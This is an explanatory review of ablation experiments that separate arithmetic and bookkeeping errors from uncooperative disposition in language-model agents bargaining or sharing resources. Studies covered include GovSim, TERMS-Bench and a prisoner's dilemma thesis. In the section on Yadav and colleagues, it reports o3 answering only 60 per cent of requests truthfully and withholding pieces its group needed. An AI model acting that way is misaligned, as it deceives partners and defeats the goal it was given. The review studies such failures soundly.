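# Removing calculation and bookkeeping from language-model agents to see which failures of cooperation remain

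## Why a failed interaction between language-model agents is hard to interpret

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses a series of actions instead of writing a single reply. The model produces only text, so a second program, the harness, writes the prompt for each turn, carries out the action the model names and reports the result. Companies and researchers now have such agents negotiate prices or divide up projects with one another, and some of these interactions fail. For example, the agents exhaust a shared resource or reject a deal that would have suited both sides.

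An interaction between language-model agents can fail for at least two reasons. The agents may have been unwilling to cooperate, or they may have been willing but got their sums wrong or lost track of the game. To find out which, researchers take over part of the agent's work, for instance by supplying a calculator or a running record of the talks, and run the same interaction again. Removing this work is an ablation, an experiment that changes one component of a set-up and compares the results.

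Some of an agent's calculation and bookkeeping exists only because of the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. If the harness gives the model only the last few messages, even a very good model will repeat offers that the other side has already refused.

### Cooperation rates and deal rates

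Much of the research uses social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly although all of them would do better if none did. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. With one common choice of points it looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A defects** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A scores more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same holds for B, so two selfish players get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each. The usual measure is the cooperation rate, which is the share of choices, or of whole games, in which the agents cooperate.

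A game with four payoff cells printed in the prompt requires little calculation, but longer games require more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, describes GovSim, a benchmark in which agents fish from a common lake, graze a common pasture or manage pollution. Of the fifteen models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource alive in only 54 per cent of runs. The survey treats this as a case of selfish incentives overriding the common good. That may be right, but an agent could also take too many fish because it miscalculated how many it could catch without depleting the lake. The survival rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

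In bargaining, the other main setting, two parties could both gain from an agreement but have to settle which one. Each has a reservation value, the worst terms it should accept rather than walk away. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of haggling over a single price, uses the standard account, in which a deal is possible when the buyer's highest acceptable price is at least as high as the seller's lowest. The range between those prices is the zone of possible agreement. The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, should be reported separately for negotiations where an acceptable deal exists and those where none does, because an agent that signs everything reaches a deal every time, even when it should walk away. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, accordingly treats avoiding contracts worse than no contract as a separate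 skill, and finds that more capable models are better at it.

Strong models now seldom fail outright in the simplest version of this task. Of the thirteen models that Zhang and colleagues tested, twelve closed at least 93 per cent of the feasible deals, and almost none signed a deal when no acceptable one existed. GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model included for reference, closed 52 per cent. The twelve differ more in how much they gained. The average share of the available gain that an agent captures is its deal rate multiplied by its share in the deals it closes. For Claude Opus 4.6 that is 0.993 × 0.699, or 0.694; for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which closed more deals than any other model, it is 0.999 × 0.523, or 0.522. A poor deal is as hard to interpret as no deal, because an agent that gives away half the gain may be accommodating or may have misread its position.

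### Competence, disposition and burden

From here on, competence means an agent's ability to find and carry out the actions that would reach a given outcome. Disposition means its tendency to choose cooperative or uncooperative actions when it is able to carry out either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that deploy agents, between the capability to perform an action and the propensity to perform it under deployment conditions.

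In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model capabilities and propensities with different mathematical functions. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the task's difficulty, a the steepness of the curve and σ an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, one that rises past a lower limit and one that falls past an upper limit, so that success peaks in a band between them. Bargaining fits this model well, because a negotiator can lose deals by never yielding or sign bad ones by always yielding. They also wrote deliberately easy questions to measure propensities, so that a lack of ability would not obscure the result. Removing calculation and bookkeeping from a negotiator's task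 follows the same reasoning.

For now, "disposition" is safest to read as a tendency under a particular prompt and set of rules, rather than a fixed character. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) expects future models to have more persistent dispositions towards cooperation, and presents its results on current models mainly as a way of developing methods.

A burden is work that an agent must do correctly before its choice can reflect its preferences. Calculation burdens are arithmetic, such as adding up what a deal is worth or comparing the total with a minimum. Bookkeeping burdens involve keeping track of facts, such as which offers the other side has refused, what each party has promised and which moves the rules currently allow.

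An agent can handle calculation but fail at bookkeeping, or the reverse. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which six parties bargained over five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each party had secret points and a minimum score. To check arithmetic, the researchers counted "wrong deals", proposals worth less to the proposer than its own minimum. GPT-3.5 made them 19 to 27 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt, while GPT-4 seldom did. Each agent saw only the last six messages, so the researchers also gave it the private plan it had written on its previous turn. When they removed the plan from otherwise identical prompts, the share of games ending in an acceptable deal fell from 45 to 28 per cent for GPT-4 and from 20 per cent to zero for GPT-3.5. Arithmetic can explain little of that loss, because wrong deals rose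 only from 1.5 to 2 per cent for GPT-4 and from 19 to 21 per cent for GPT-3.5. But the plan provided forethought as well as memory, and the samples were small, so the result does not measure the effect of bookkeeping alone.

Agents can fail to agree even when they want the same thing. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave each of two agents a private table showing what every outcome was worth to it. In some games, outcomes worth more to one agent were also worth more to the other, so the agents only had to discover their shared interest. Pairs of agents running on the same 2023 model agreed in 35 to 75 per cent of these games. GPT-4 agents agreed in 58 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of games where their interests were opposed, though with about fifteen runs per game the difference could be chance. When GPT-4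 agents did agree in the shared-interest games, they obtained 99 per cent of the possible payoff. Unwillingness to cooperate is unlikely to explain why they failed to agree in the others.

### One negotiation that fails in three ways

Different causes can lead to the same result. In a hypothetical negotiation, a buyer and a seller must agree on a price and a delivery time. Each has a private point value for every option and should walk away from any deal that totals less than its minimum.

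| | Buyer's points | Seller's points |
|---|---|---|
| Low price | 60 | 10 |
| Middle price | 40 | 30 |
| High price | 10 | 60 |
| Fast delivery | 40 | 15 |
| Slow delivery | 10 | 40 |
| **Minimum total** | **60** | **45** |

Three prices and two delivery times make six possible deals.

| Deal | Buyer's total | Seller's total | Acceptable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, fast | 100 | 25 | buyer only |
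| Low, slow | 70 | 50 | both |
| Middle, fast | 80 | 45 | both |
| Middle, slow | 50 | 70 | seller only |
| High, fast | 50 | 75 | seller only |
| High, slow | 20 | 100 | seller only |

The agents could therefore agree on either low/slow or middle/fast. Suppose the same pair negotiates three times, with a limit on the number of rounds, and never reaches a deal.

In one run, the seller offers middle/fast. The buyer adds 40 and 40 and gets 50 instead of 80. It refuses the offer because 50 is below its minimum, and the rounds run out.

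In another, the buyer opens by proposing low/fast. This is worth only 25 to the seller, who rejects it. The buyer then loses track of the refusal, proposes low/fast again on its next turn, and keeps proposing it until the end.

In the remaining run, the seller refuses low/fast and offers middle/fast. The buyer correctly calculates that the offer is worth 80 points, notes that this is above 60, and holds out for the 100 points that only low/fast would bring.

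Each run enters the deal rate as the same zero. The buyer that forgets and the buyer that holds out may even make an identical list of offers. A calculator would repair the run with the wrong sum. A state summary, a structured record of the talks so far, would repair the run with the forgotten refusal. Neither would change the buyer that holds out, which already has its arithmetic and its history right. (It might still have guessed wrongly how far the seller would go, so even this run is not proof of an uncooperative disposition.)

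Reading the transcripts can only partly explain a failure. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that work in pairs, used a language model to sort every failed run by its symptoms and traced the failures to gaps in communication, in keeping commitments and in anticipating the partner. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) started from 700 descriptions of failures and found that successful pairs more often asked each other for specific facts, combined what they learned and recomputed the result. Both studies locate where an exchange broke down, but an agent that breaks a promise in a transcript could have forgotten it or dropped it on purpose. The agent's private reasoning may show which, but models can also produce reasoning that justifies a choice after the fact.

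### The basic comparison

An experiment can separate cases that cannot be told apart from a transcript. The researcher runs the game without help, then runs it again with the help added and everything else unchanged, including the model and the random seeds, which are the numbers that fix chance events such as who moves first and how many points each option carries. If a calculator raises the deal rate, arithmetic was preventing some deals. The failures that remain are called residual failures, and a separate argument is needed to show how much they reflect the agents' disposition. The comparison also depends on uptake, meaning whether the agent consulted the help and acted on it, because a buyer that never opens its calculator still has to do the arithmetic itself.

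Zhang and colleagues follow this design closely. All their agents face the same seeded negotiations against the same scripted counterpart, and in one set of tests only how much the agent knows about the other side varies. They used a script because a second language model would add its own variability to every result, making it unclear which model's behaviour had caused a failure. But because a script has no disposition to discover, this sort of experiment can isolate one negotiator's behaviour but shows less about how two models fail together.

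Even with fixed seeds, a model's outputs can vary between runs. Anthropic advises several trials of each task because of this variation, and calculates that an agent that succeeds 75 per cent of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. The buyer that computes 40 + 40 = 50 in one run may get 80 in the next without a calculator. A single pair of runs, one with help and one without, therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of the help, and the comparison has to be between rates over repeated runs.

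The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. An agent that makes errors needs better tools or a better harness, while an unwilling one needs different training or incentives. The wrong remedy can do damage. Suppose a buyer misadds, but a developer concludes from the failed runs that it is stubborn and trains it to be more accommodating. The buyer would then start to accept deals that it believes are worth 50, including some that really are worth 50.

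Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried both sorts of remedy on models from 2025. Ten copies of a model held different pieces of information and needed each other's pieces to finish tasks. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the prompt told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. A scripted policy finished about 204 tasks, the most the rules allow. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of that total, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. o3's record fits either explanation, since it answered only 60 per cent of requests truthfully and submitted only 45 per cent of the tasks for which it held every piece.

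The researchers then added either a three-step protocol (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once) or a small bonus for each piece sent. The bonus raised o3's output by 191 per cent and the protocol by 83 per cent. For GPT-4.1-mini, which had submitted barely a tenth of the tasks it could have finished, the protocol raised output more (64 per cent) than the bonus did (20 per cent). This is roughly what one would expect if o3's main problem was unwillingness to cooperate and GPT-4.1-mini's was a lack of skill. GPT-5-mini does not fit this pattern. Yadav and colleagues class its main problem as withholding, yet it gained more from the protocol (99 per cent) than from the bonus (75 per cent). One likely reason is that the protocol orders the agent to share as well as spelling out the procedure.

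## What each kind of help gives the agent

A calculator does arithmetic that the buyer could have done itself, while a copy of the seller's private scores gives the buyer information it could not have calculated. If the deal rate rises in both cases, only the rise with the calculator is evidence that trouble with arithmetic had been preventing some deals.

### Five forms of help

| Form of help | Example | What the agent still has to do |
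|---|---|---|
| Answer on request | A calculator | Notice that it needs a sum, set the sum up and use the answer |
| Derived fact, unasked | A table of its own scores, a list of legal actions, a summary of past moves | Decide what the facts mean for its next move |
| Hidden fact | The other side's scores or type | Decide how to use what it has learned |
| Recommendation | A program's suggestion for the next offer | Follow the suggestion or ignore it |
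| Action carried out for the agent | An automatic reply to every request | Nothing, as far as that action goes |

A calculator and a table of scores both help with the same sums, but a calculator helps only a buyer that decides to use it. With the table, the buyer doesn't have to do the calculation or decide to do it. If a table raises the deal rate and a calculator doesn't, the agent may be able to add but fail to see when it should.

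One kind of help gives the agent a hidden fact, something it could not have worked out with certainty, such as the other side's type, meaning the private characteristics that govern how it bargains. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tell a negotiator its counterpart's true reservation value, urgency and stance. Another kind of help carries out an action on the agent's behalf. In some of Yadav and colleagues' runs, the harness automatically answered every request for information.

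### The content test

The content test asks what the help depends on, and whether it does any of the choosing.

Let I be everything the harness has shown the agent so far: the rules, the goal, the agent's own scores, and the messages and moves it has seen. Help removes work if it is a function of I alone, written g(I). An agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, already takes I as input, so an agent given g(I) could in principle have computed g(I) itself and acted the same way without help. Such help makes some policies easier to follow but adds no new ones, so the ceiling, the best result reachable under the rules, does not change.

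Help changes the game's information if it also depends on a hidden fact. A buyer cannot reliably follow the policy "Offer the lowest price the seller will accept" without knowing that price. Once the harness reveals the price, the buyer can follow the policy, and the best result it can expect may improve. The buyer might then do better even if it had never made an arithmetic mistake.

Help replaces part of the agent's policy if it ranks the options by which one the agent should choose, or acts for the agent, even if it uses no hidden facts. For example, a program could recommend an offer using only the buyer's own scores and the list of offers the seller has refused. The buyer could have worked out everything the program told it, but the result would now partly measure the program's skill at bargaining. If the buyer followed every recommendation, the result would almost entirely measure that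 skill.

A table of the buyer's own scores ranks the deals by their value to the buyer. If nobody else were involved, the buyer would take the top deal. In bargaining, the other side will often refuse that deal, so the buyer must still decide how much to ask for and when to give way. An agent given a list of legal actions must also still choose among them, unless only one is legal.

In the six-party game described earlier, each agent saw only the last six messages. A state summary listing all earlier offers would still count as removing bookkeeping, because the agents had seen those offers once, even though a model with no other memory could not have recovered them. But a summary can also include guesses. "The seller has refused low/fast twice" is a record, while "The seller will not move on price" is a guess about the seller's hidden limits. A summary written by a second language model can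 easily contain both.

### The rules test

Help can also come with other changes. The rules test is whether the payoffs, the available actions and the description of the goal are the same with and without the help.

The bonus that Yadav and colleagues gave for each piece of information sent fails this test because it changes the payoffs. A calculator also fails if each call uses up one of a limited number of rounds, since the buyer then loses a chance to make an offer whenever it checks a sum. The goal is the easiest of the three to change by accident. For example, a summary headed "Progress towards agreement" suggests to the buyer that it should agree, when its instructions were to score points and walk away from anything below 60.

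### The tests applied to the buyer and the seller

The buyer and seller from the earlier example had six possible deals, two of which were acceptable to both. Suppose the harness gives the buyer a table of its own totals, from 100 points for low/fast down to 20 for high/slow. Every number comes from points the buyer already had, and nothing else about the game changes, so the table passes both tests. Like a calculator, it would fix only the run with the wrong sum.

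A table with both sides' totals and minimums fails the content test because it depends on the seller's private points. The buyer can now see that low/fast is worth 25 to a seller who needs 45. If the buyer then settles for middle/fast, its earlier refusals probably came from a wrong guess about the seller. That would be a useful finding, but about information rather than arithmetic. Showing the seller the same table changes the game further. The seller would learn that the buyer can accept 60 points, and might insist on low/slow, which is worth 50 to the seller, over middle/fast, which is worth 45.

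A list of the two deals acceptable to both sides, low/slow and middle/fast, gives the buyer even more help. It reveals the seller's limits and rules out four of the six options, so a buyer that picked from it at random would close a deal with any seller willing to accept its own minimum. The list's heading also hints that agreement is the goal. A deal rate near 100 per cent with this list would therefore show little beyond the buyer's ability to read it.

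### A hard case: universalization in the shared fishery

Some help is hard to classify even with both tests. The best-documented example comes from GovSim, the benchmark of shared lakes, pastures and rivers that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024).

In the fishery, five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit, but if it falls below 5 tons the lake is dead. After each harvest, the agents see one another's catches and talk. A run lasts at most twelve months, and the prompt tells each fisherman to optimise his income in the long run. The pasture and pollution scenarios use the same equations, with flocks eating grass in one and factories polluting a river in the other.

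If the lake holds h tons, it recovers by the next month from a total catch of x tons when 2(h − x) ≥ h, so the group can take at most half the stock. From a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 tons each. Agents that do this every month end with 120 tons each, while agents that empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each on average. Even an agent that cares only about its own catch has little reason to empty the lake. If the other four take 10 tons each and it takes the remaining 60, it gets nothing afterwards.

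Most of the models emptied the lake anyway, usually in the first month. Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents weren't thinking through the long-term effects of their catches. As a remedy, they borrowed universalization, the idea from moral philosophy and psychology of judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. They added a line to each agent's memory stating that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", and the harness filled in the value of F.

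The paper defines F as the threshold for the whole group, which would be 50 for a full lake. But F appears to be each agent's equal share, because the pollution prompt gives 10 widgets per factory and the pasture prompt mentions 10 hectares of grass. If so, the harness did two steps for the agent. It halved the stock and divided the result by five.

Read literally, the line passes both tests. F follows from the stock and the rules, which every agent has seen, and the line contains no order and leaves the payoffs, actions and stated goal unchanged. But it also prompts the agent to consider what happens if all the agents behave alike, which it might never have done on its own. It also gives a figure per person, so the agents no longer have to agree on how to divide the catch.

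*Theory of Scene* (2026), a study of how agents coordinate, leaves the line out of its GovSim runs because "it would hand the agent, from outside, the reasoning" that a coordination method should produce. The study also removes the talks between harvests, which fails the rules test because it changes the available actions. When Piatti and colleagues removed the talks for four of the stronger models, the share of catches above the threshold rose by about 21 percentage points.

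### What the line did

In the models and scenarios that had room to improve, the line lengthened survival by four months on average and raised each agent's total catch by an average of 29 units. Piatti and colleagues left out Claude 3 Opus because of its cost. The gains varied widely. The table gives the mean number of months survived over five runs, without and with the line, for some of the models.

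| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

The equations and the arithmetic that the line supplied were the same in every scenario. Missing arithmetic therefore cannot explain why Claude 3 Haiku sustained the lake's fish stock for the full year but ruined the river within about two months. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, while the other scenarios require an agent to relate two quantities, such as widgets and clean water.

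In the fishery, GPT-4o survived all twelve months without the line, but its agents caught only 71 tons each, about 6 tons a month. With the line they caught 117. An agent that had been guessing at the safe amount would fish more once it had a figure for it, whereas a moral appeal for restraint would hardly have that effect.

### Could the models do the sum already?

Piatti and colleagues also tested the skills involved separately, with 150 generated questions per test in each scenario. In one test, the model had to predict next month's stock if everyone took a given amount. In another, it had to choose its own catch with no group to talk to. In two more, it had to find the largest catch per agent that would let the stock recover, and it was instructed to assume equal catches in only one of these.

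Scores on all four tests correlated with survival across the models, with R² (the share of the variation in survival that a score accounts for) between 0.69 and 0.92. The test of choosing a catch alone had the highest R², as expected, because it is nearly the same task as the game. Better models also tend to be better at everything, so these correlations cannot show that a particular skill caused survival.

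In the fishery, adding the line took both Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B from collapse in the first month to survival for twelve months. When asked for the sustainable threshold under the assumption of equal catches, Haiku had answered correctly in 9 per cent of the fishery questions and Llama-3-70B in all of them. The line plausibly gave Haiku a number it could not compute. Llama-3-70B could compute the number when asked, but only 4 per cent of the catches it chose on its own were sustainable. A calculator would probably have helped it little, because it needed something to make it run the calculation or give weight to the result.

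The pasture results complicate this account. The line made no difference to Llama-3-70B's survival there, even though the model found the threshold 97 per cent of the time and predicted the next month's grass far better than the next month's fish (76 per cent against 16).

### Replications with other models

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs for each of the original models and five for each new one. DeepSeek-V3 lasted twelve months without the line and caught 119.4 of a possible 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without the line and twelve with it. Without it, each of the five agents caught 20 tons in the first month, an equal share of the whole stock. With it, they averaged exactly 10 tons a month for the year. Splitting the whole stock instead of only what can grow back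 looks more like a planning error than greed, although an agent that expected the others to take 20 tons might also have taken its share while it could.

The same researchers built a reversed scenario, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, in which housemates must clear rubbish before it makes the house unlivable. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, whose fisheries had all collapsed within two months, lasted the full twelve months here with no added line. This suggests that the equations were not the only reason they failed in the fishery. But a model that tends to name large numbers would overfish a lake and keep a house very clean, so the contrast does not show that the models were more willing to cooperate over rubbish.

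Two other replications varied the wording of the line. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, worked with small open models and found that the improvement came mainly from the number and little from the principle of universalization. Prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that older models benefited most from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied. The newest models named in the three replications, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, date from December 2024 and January 2025, so this is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

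### What a number on its own would separate

The original line combines several kinds of help, and an experimenter could supply them one at a time. For a full lake, the versions might look like this:

| Added line | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| If the total catch is above 50 tons, there will be fewer fish next month than now. | The group's threshold |
| If the total catch is above 50 tons, there will be fewer fish next month than now. An equal share of 50 tons is 10 tons each. | The threshold and the division |
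| Before you choose, ask what would happen if everyone did the same. | The consideration, with no number |
| If everyone fishes more than 10 tons, there will be fewer fish next month than now. | The share and the consideration together |

The version that gives only the group's threshold comes closest to supplying just the arithmetic. It mentions no individual and leaves the agents to decide how much each one takes. If it prevented Claude 3 Haiku's collapse as well as the original line did, Haiku's inability to calculate the threshold would be a good explanation for that collapse. Llama-3-70B could already calculate the threshold, so the informative version for this model is the one that asks the question without giving a number. If the question alone kept the fish population from collapsing, the model was able to calculate the threshold during the game but was not doing so. If only the number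 worked, the model's ability to calculate a threshold in a test was not enough for it to do so during the game.

An agent that reads "10 tons" may also simply copy the number as a quota without understanding the lake. Copying would explain GPT-4o-mini's average of exactly 10 tons a month as well as any other explanation. Giving agents the group's total of 50 tons instead would help distinguish copying from understanding. An agent that understood the figure would divide it by five, while one that copied it would ask for 50 tons and empty the lake.

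## Calculators and payoff tables

An agent that bargains over several issues can misjudge an offer by looking up the wrong points, adding them up wrong, or comparing the total incorrectly with its minimum.

In a repeated game, an agent needs to add up its payoffs over all the rounds. Suppose it plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report against tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 10 × 3 = 30 points. If it always defects, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total. An agent that compares only the payoffs of a single round will defect, because 5 is more than 3. A greedy agent that added up all ten rounds would cooperate until the last one, so the early defection comes from an incomplete calculation, even though it looks like greed.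 The full calculation also requires predicting how the partner will respond, which a calculator can't do.

### Calling a calculator and reading a table

An agent that uses a calculator must still give it the right inputs. A buyer considering the middle price with fast delivery should enter 40 + 40. If it looks up slow delivery by mistake and enters 40 + 10, the calculator correctly returns 50, and the buyer refuses a deal that is actually worth 80. A scoring function, which takes the name of a deal and returns its total, would prevent this mistake. A table of totals would also remove the need to decide which deals to check.

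| Help | Looks up the points | Adds them | Compares the total with the minimum | Decides which deals to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General calculator | Agent | Program | Agent | Agent |
| Scoring function | Program | Program | Agent | Agent |
| Table of all totals | Program | Program | Agent | Program |

A table becomes harder to use as the number of deals grows. The buyer and seller had six possible deals, but the six-party game that Abdelnabi and colleagues designed had 720, and finding one row among 720 is extra work for the agent. In a repeated game, the usual four-cell table gives the payoffs for only one round, so the agent still has to add them up across rounds.

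The harness can log every call to a calculator, so an experimenter can check whether the agent used it and entered the right numbers. Reading a table leaves no such record, so the experimenter has to ask the agent what a particular deal is worth or how many points it has so far.

### Telling the agent to do its own sums

Before tools were common in these experiments, researchers tried to reduce arithmetic errors through the prompt. Abdelnabi and colleagues, working with models from 2023, told each agent to privately calculate its own score for every recent deal, infer what the other parties wanted, list some candidate deals, choose one and plan ahead before it spoke. They then removed some of these steps and ran 20 games with each version of the prompt. A game succeeded if the final deal met the minimums of at least five of the six parties, including the party proposing the project and the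 one funding it.

| Model | Step removed | Successful games | Proposals below the agent's own minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Calculating its own scores | 45% → 81% | 1.5% → 1.4% |
| GPT-4 | Inferring others' preferences | 81% → 60% | 1.4% → 0.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Calculating its own scores | 20% → 14% | 19% → 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Inferring others' preferences | 20% → 0% | 19% → 27% |

(For GPT-4, the prompts in both comparisons already lacked the step of listing candidates, and the test of inferring preferences started from the version without the calculation.)

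GPT-3.5 did slightly worse without the calculation step. It made more proposals below its own minimum, as expected if writing out the sums had helped, but it succeeded in only about one fewer game out of 20. GPT-4 did much better without the step, although its arithmetic was equally good either way. Listing its own score for every past deal may have kept GPT-4 focused on its own points when it needed to find terms that five parties could accept, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

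An agent instructed to calculate has to use part of its answer to do the arithmetic. A calculator or payoff table would do that work for it, so GPT-4's improvement without that instruction isn't evidence against these tools. But if GPT-4 had done worse because it focused on its own scores, a table of those scores could have the same effect. Inferring the other parties' preferences made a larger difference to GPT-3.5 than calculating its own scores did, and a calculator could not have inferred those preferences.

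### Tools and arithmetic questions in the prisoner's dilemma

In *The Agent's Dilemma*, a 2024–2025 master's thesis at the University of Bologna, Cremonini measured what agents understood about a game separately from how they played it. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Ministral 8B, played games of 10 or 20 rounds against scripts that always cooperated, always defected or played tit for tat. The prompt described two suspects and gave the payoffs as years in prison, so that the models would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma and play from memory.

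The thesis compares three kinds of agent. The plain agent had only the rules and history of the game. The tool-based agent could also telephone a "lawyer", a short program. In some games, the program always recommended cooperation or always recommended defection, whatever the payoffs. In others, the agent had to enter the four possible prison sentences, and the program returned the best move for a single round, choosing at random if there was no clear answer. The debate-based agent was two copies of a model talking to each other. One played a suspect, who made the choice without seeing the payoffs, and the other played a lawyer, who saw the payoffs but could not choose.

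Both versions of the telephone recommend an action without reporting how many years the agent has received, so neither is a calculator in the sense used here. Under the content test, they replace part of the agent's policy.

After each round, Cremonini asked the agent to predict its partner's next move, count the rounds played, name the longest and shortest prison sentences it could receive in a round, and add up its sentence so far. A calculator would do that addition for the agent.

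| Correct answers | Plain agent | Tool-based agent | Debate-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's next move | 79% | 64% | 49% |
| Rounds played | 99% | 77% | 71% |
| Longest sentence | 92% | 88% | 67% |
| Shortest sentence | 64% | 76% | 48% |
| Total years so far | 46% | 63% | 35% |

With the tool, agents got their total right more often but did worse at counting rounds, even though the prompt stated the number. The improvement in the totals is odd, because the tool didn't compute them. Cremonini suggests that using the tool drew the models' attention to the payoffs. But the version that required them to enter the payoffs brought no significant further improvement on these questions.

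The tool may instead have made the sum easier by making play more repetitive. The plain GPT-4o-mini agent was almost always right about its total when its opponent cooperated or played tit for tat, and very often wrong when its opponent always defected. This model almost never defected first. Against a constant defector in the standard dilemma, it would therefore receive 15 years in the first round and 10 in each later round in which it defected, so its total would mix two numbers. An agent that defects from the start on its lawyer's advice receives 10 years every round and only has to multiply 10 by the number of rounds.

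### Whether better comprehension brought more cooperation

The plain agents cooperated in 52 per cent of rounds on average, the tool-based agents in 47 per cent and the debate-based agents in 42 per cent. The tool appears to have improved the arithmetic and slightly reduced cooperation, though these averages combine games in which cooperating means different things.

Cremonini used three sets of payoffs, given here as points, where a higher number means a shorter sentence:

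| Game | Both cooperate | Agent defects, partner cooperates | Agent cooperates, partner defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 5 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Prisoner's Confusion | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In Prisoner's Delight, an agent gains by cooperating whatever its partner does (5 instead of 0, or 15 instead of 10), but both players do better if both defect. Swapping the names of the two actions turns it into the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. An agent seeking only the shortest prison sentence in the current round would never cooperate in the Dilemma and always cooperate in Delight. In Confusion, that agent's best move is to match its partner.

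An agent that simply obeyed the tool would cooperate about 50 per cent of the time. It would always cooperate in the third of games where the tool recommended cooperation, and never in the third where it recommended defection. In the rest, the program's calculation would lead it to cooperate in Delight, defect in the Dilemma and pick at random in Confusion, which also averages 50 per cent. The observed averages were 49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 46 per cent for Ministral 8B, compared with 73 and 31 per cent without the tool. Cremonini likewise finds that the agents followed the fixed advice without question. The overall fall from 52 to 47 per cent is therefore almost no evidence of whether better arithmetic makes an agent more or less cooperative.

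The debate-based agents cooperated less when their lawyer argued for cooperation and more when it argued for defection. They also answered every question worse than the plain agents. Their results can't isolate comprehension either, because the debate changed both who could see the payoffs and how the agent reached its decision.

The plain agents named the longest possible sentence correctly 92 per cent of the time, but their choices barely differed between the three sets of payoffs. So they had at least some of the relevant numbers, which had little influence on their play. A payoff table might not have changed this, since the prompt already contained the payoffs. The evidence is thin, though, because the thesis reports 252 games, which works out at one for each combination of model, agent, advice, payoffs, opponent and length.

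Agents also did not always use the tool as intended, a problem that could arise with any calculator. In early trials, they called it repeatedly until the conversation stalled. Cremonini forbade repeated calls in the prompt and added a program to manage them, after which a few agents did not call the tool at all. Cremonini still counted their games as tool-based in the analysis.

### Feeding a score back to a bargaining agent

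In bargaining, a harness can compute what an agent's plan is worth and report the number back. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, did this for buyers haggling over goods such as cameras and drones. The buyer writes down its reasoning, the harness scores it, and the buyer reads the score before it continues. The score is

1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR.

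Consumer surplus (CS) is the share the buyer would keep of the gap between the seller's cost and the highest price the buyer would accept. Negotiation power (NP) measures how far the price has fallen from the seller's opening offer towards the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio (AR) measures how similar the item is to the one the buyer wanted. The researchers fitted the weights to the choices of 20 people who compared pairs of negotiations.

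The method raised the average result by 0.50 points for GPT-4o, 0.39 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with buyers that reasoned without a score. Oh and colleagues also report that the deal rate rose by 19.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 14.4 per cent for each of the other two. This would be good evidence that arithmetic errors had been preventing deals if the score had only corrected the buyers' sums.

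But the score goes well beyond correcting arithmetic. It also gives the buyer a reason to think about the seller's position, because both CS and NP depend on the seller's cost, which the buyer can't see. Oh and colleagues want this effect, which they call opponent-aware reasoning. In the published example, the buyer starts by assuming a cost of $300 and revises it to $350 after the seller makes only a small concession. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $500, the seller opened at $550 and the price on the table is $400. With an assumed cost of $300, CS is 100/200, NP is 150/250 and the score for the right item is 2.14. With an assumed cost of $350, the same price scores 2.44, so the buyer's new guess makes the same offer look better.

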